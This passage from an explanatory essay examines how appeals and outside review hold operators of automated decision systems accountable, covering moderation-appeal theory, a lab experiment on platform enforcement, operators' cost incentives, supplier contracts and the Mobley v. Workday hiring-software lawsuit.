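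Douek thinks lawmakers misunderstand moderation because they picture it as a kind of court, in which moderators apply rules to one post after another. So they try to hold platforms accountable through court-like procedures for each user. She wants them to regulate the decisions platforms make before any individual case. For example, a platform's choice of how certain its classifier must be before it removes a post affects millions of posts at once. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, sums up an earlier draft of her paper as advice to learn from administrative law instead of the courts.

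Kate Klonick, who studied the creation of Meta's Oversight Board, replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023). She objects that calling some things "systemic" and others not does not amount to systems thinking, which she describes as taking in "both the ocean and the wave". On this view, appeals are worth studying as part of the system.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if appeals serve as evidence about the system as well as a remedy for individuals. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a paper by three Meta employees, proposes a way to use them as evidence. It starts from the fact that platforms usually measure their accuracy by having experts audit a random sample of decisions. The auditors work from the same rulebook as the software, so they can miss the same errors. Successful appeals offer a separate check, because each is a removal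 that the platform has admitted was wrong.

Suppose a platform removes a million posts, having declared in advance that at most 3 percent of its removals will be wrong. If it later reverses 47,000 of them on appeal, and those reversals are correct, at least 4.7 percent of the removals were wrong and the platform missed its target. Even if some reversals were mistakes or gestures of goodwill, it still missed the target unless these made up more than 36 percent of the total. The platform could also find this out before all the appeals are decided. If the reversals arrive steadily, the count passes 30,000 when about 64 percent of them are in.

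A similar check works for posts that the platform wrongly left up. If it removes a million posts, then removes another 140,000 that it had first judged acceptable after users report them, it initially caught at most about 88 percent of the posts that broke its rules.

These checks can show that an operator missed its target, but not that it met it. The insurer's 192 reversals prove only that at least 0.19 percent of its refusals were wrong, although the true figure is 8 percent. If it had promised to keep errors below 1 percent, about 16 percent of the wrongly refused customers would have had to appeal for the reversals to show that it had broken that promise. The method also excludes reversals based on new evidence, such as a medical record that a doctor forgot to send, because the first decision may have been reasonable given the evidence on file.

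Agarwal and colleagues prove that an alarm set to sound when reversals exceed the upper end of the audit's own estimate of errors would almost never sound, however bad the decisions became. If decisions get worse and the audit measures the decline correctly, the number of reversals it allows for rises too. If the alarm did sound, it would point to a fault in the audit or the records.

Checking a system's accuracy by counting reversals on appeal depends on the operator's cooperation. A platform can reduce the number of reversals by granting fewer appeals, without correcting anything. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of their software's accuracy, but not to commit to a target beforehand. It also doesn't define accuracy, so a platform could calculate it from complaint outcomes, and those outcomes could then never show that the published figure was wrong.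 Reversal counts also cannot reveal discrimination, and they give less protection to groups that appeal less.

Agarwal and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical and does not apply the method to any platform's records. They do show that data for it exist, citing the European Commission's estimate that, in the Act's first two years, users contested about 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems and platforms reversed about 30 percent of them.

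### What the experiments found

*Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (Fiala and Husovec, 2022) describes the laboratory game behind the EU's dispute settlement bodies, which tested whether outside review changes decisions. The experiment paired 148 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. One student in each pair played the platform and had 15 seconds to judge whether a maze had a solution. Answering "yes" counted as taking content down. The student risked losing earnings for wrongly keeping content up, but not for wrongly removing it.

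The other student played the content's creator, who saw the maze for longer and lost 4 tokens when the platform removed the content. The creator could pay 2 tokens to protest, but the protest reached the platform only a quarter of the time. For about half of the students, the second part of the game added an outside body. A creator whose protest had failed could pay this body 5 tokens. If the creator won, they got the content back and received 8 tokens, and the platform had to pay.

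| Result in the last 15 rounds | Without an outside body | With an outside body |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcomes that were correct | 58% | 75% |
| First decisions that were correct, easy mazes | 61% | 74% |
| First decisions that were correct, difficult mazes | 56% | 55% |
| Wrongful removals, as a share of first decisions | 30% | 19% |
| Content wrongly kept up, as a share of first decisions | 12% | 18% |
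| Removals that creators protested | 12% | 44% |

Final outcomes improved mainly because of the outside body's rulings. Fiala and Husovec programmed that body never to make a mistake, so some improvement was bound to follow once creators used it. The first decisions matter more for judging deterrence, and overall they did not improve significantly. Students playing the platform removed less lawful content but left up more unlawful content.

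The students' first decisions became significantly more accurate on easy mazes, where a little more care helped, but on difficult mazes they could not do better in 15 seconds, however much they stood to lose. Operators probably face a similar limit. A bank that fears appeals can stop counting repaid loans as open, but it cannot predict perfectly who will repay.

The outside body shifted earnings from platforms to creators without changing the total much. Platforms' average earnings per round fell from 9.44 to 8.22 tokens, and creators' rose from 7.24 to 8.19. A game with students and mazes cannot show how large the effect would be at a real company. The outside body's rulings were also binding, unlike those under the Digital Services Act.

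Another experiment tested quality control inside the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over former soldiers' benefits. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2019 study of this review by Ames, Handan-Nader, Ho and Marcus. The Board sent a random 5 to 10 percent of its draft decisions to quality reviewers, but this had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court later sent cases back. In Shavell's model, random checks work only if the expected penalty outweighs the gain from deciding wrongly, so a second reader may achieve little where nobody is penalized for mistakes. The study tested an internal check, so it provides no direct evidence about outside appeals.

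Neither experiment measured how a case fee or an outside ruling affects the error rate of a real bank, insurer or platform. Individual cases suggest that outside pressure can change a system. Such pressure may have led SCHUFA to simplify its credit score, but it is unclear what the company would have done without the lawsuits. The UK ombudsman's fees and powers apply to every firm it covers, so there is no similar group of firms to compare them with.

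Published complaints are not enough to measure how appeals affect operators. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes complaints about named financial firms. If complaints about a bank fall after publication begins, the bank may have corrected its mistakes, lost customers or settled more disputes before they reached the Bureau. A better test would introduce outside review for some randomly chosen firms or regions before others, and have independent reviewers check random samples of decisions in both groups.

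### Cheaper than fixing the software

An operator can spend less on appeals without making fewer mistakes. If the insurer can pay a customer £300 before the £650 fee is due, it saves money by conceding every good complaint. Paying all 240 customers would cost £72,000, or £9 for each wrong refusal instead of £26.70. The outside body would never see the cases, and the software would keep making the same mistakes.

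Conceding the bad complaints too would be cheaper still. Paying all 1,160 complainants would cost £348,000, compared with £811,600 to defend the cases. But an insurer that pays everyone who complains will soon receive more complaints, so it may decide to contest the bad ones, at a loss of £350 each, to discourage future complainants.

Shavell concludes that settlements do not weaken the threat of appeal, but his adjudicator is separate from the two parties who settle. An insurer judging its own refusals is both adjudicator and party. By settling, it pays only the few customers who complain and keeps what it saved on the rest. A host can make quiet settlements less attractive by charging a fee for conceded cases, as Italy's dispute settlement body does, and by including those cases when it looks for patterns.

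Discouraging complaints can save an operator more money than correcting errors. If the insurer cuts the appeal rate among wrongly refused customers from 3 to 1 percent by hiding the appeal form or answering slowly, it saves £142,400 a year, compared with £106,800 from halving its errors. If unfounded appeals also fall by two-thirds, the total saving is about £541,000, and the insurer can present the fall in complaints as better service. An operator that can ignore adverse rulings, as Australian officials did during Robodebt, has little need to discourage appeals.

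People also stop complaining on their own once they learn that it is useless. In the version of Fiala and Husovec's game without an outside body, creators protested against 20 percent of removals in the first 15 rounds but only 12 percent in the last 15, although the platforms were by then making more mistakes. A regulator that sees few complaints should therefore check whether customers know how to complain and whether those who tried have received an answer. It could ask a random sample of people whom the operator refused.

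Fees can also make an operator too lenient. In the insurer's case, 1 percent of correctly refused customers appeal and each appeal costs £650, so the expected fee per correct refusal is £6.50. A lender will not approve someone likely to default on £5,000 to avoid a fee that small. But a platform that earns almost nothing from a single post may leave up a threat rather than risk a fee of several hundred euros. Fiala and Husovec warn that severe penalties could have this effect, and recommend setting them carefully.

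The risk is greater when only one side can appeal. In Shavell's model, if only one person has the right to appeal, decisions in that person's favour go unchallenged. A borrower who is given a loan she cannot afford will not appeal, at least until she falls behind on it. Under the Digital Services Act, people who report posts can appeal as well as people who write them. A platform can therefore face an appeal for wrongly removing a post or for wrongly leaving one up, though the second happens only if the person harmed by the post knows about it and reports it.

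### Why the cost may stop at the operator

The organisation that pays for appeals often cannot fix the software. Suppose a supplier sells the same system to 40 insurers, each with the figures in the example. Together they spend about £8.5 million a year on appeals over wrong refusals. If the supplier could halve the errors for £1 million, the insurers would together save almost £4.3 million a year. But each would save only £106,800, so none would pay for the work alone. The supplier has little reason to pay for it either unless customers threaten to leave, and switching is expensive once a system is part of their daily work.

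A contract can pass the cost to the supplier or leave it with the operator. A supplier may cap its liability at, say, one year's licence fees, or promise only that the software will run as described. Software can run as described even if 8 percent of its refusals are wrong. An indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses, can protect either party. The supplier may promise to cover the insurer's losses from faults in the model, or the insurer may have to cover claims against the supplier because the insurer chose the settings. A large bank can negotiate these terms, but a small lender will probably have to accept them.

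The supplier may not know that its system is making mistakes. The insurer's 192 lost appeals stay in its complaints department, where each looks like a separate dispute. Together, the 40 insurers would lose 7,680 appeals a year, enough to show, for example, that the software mishandles claims with receipts in a foreign currency. But the insurers may be reluctant to share their records because they compete with one another, must protect customers' data, and may fear that a written record of errors will help people who sue them.

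Feedback from appeals can also mislead the supplier. If it retrains its model only on reversed refusals, the model improves for the kinds of people who appeal, but mistakes about everyone else remain. An operator that wants a better model should send its supplier a reviewed random sample of refusals along with the appeals. The contract can require this. It can also require the supplier to keep old versions of the model and to tell all its customers when one customer finds a fault.

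### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California tests whether people can hold a developer directly responsible. Workday sells recruitment software that more than 11,500 organisations use, and employers can use it to compare applicants with a job. In 2023 job seekers sued Workday rather than the employers that had turned them down. They allege that its software discriminated against Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities.

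Workday's main defence is that it makes no hiring decisions. Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case in 2024. On 22 June 2026 she let most of the later amendments stand, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She held that Californian law could cover people outside the state who applied for jobs elsewhere, because Workday had allegedly acted from its Californian headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software can screen out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in their employment. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not added it by the proper procedure. Workday calls the allegations false and says its tools look only at job qualifications.

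These rulings decided which claims could go ahead, not whether Workday discriminated. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people with age discrimination claims to join a single collective action, and more than 15,000 have joined. The plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants, and the court has scheduled a hearing for March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

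On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to refuse to certify the classes and to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that the classes would include millions of people who applied for thousands of vacancies at hundreds of employers over six years. The lawsuit challenges three features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, one measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and one finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday states that two companies built them with different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. If that is right, a court might have to examine the employers one by one.

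Workday also argues that, for most of the 15,000 people in the age collective, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. An applicant cannot easily answer this because she does not know which features an employer had switched on, so the proof has to come from the records of Workday and its customers. The plaintiffs' data did not include applicants' ages, so their expert did not analyse age. The expert also gave no opinion on whether the software caused the rejections.

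One of Workday's arguments is weaker than it looks, because a biased tool could change who gets rejected without changing how many people do. The company points out that the plaintiffs' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. But most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, with or without AI. Testing for such bias would require comparing the ages, races and qualifications of the people rejected at both groups of employers.

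The lawsuit avoids some of the weaknesses of an appeal against an operator. An applicant who persuades one employer to reconsider her may change the outcome for one vacancy. A judgment against Workday could lead it to change software that thousands of employers use, and with a large class, the cost of a fault would depend on how many people it harmed, not on how many complained. But the case has taken more than three years, and a win would probably bring an applicant money rather than the job.

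Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027. If she grants them, most applicants would have to sue separately, and few are likely to. Lawsuits over hiring software have been rare so far. Claims Journal reports that, according to experts, one possible reason is that many applicants don't know when an employer uses the software.
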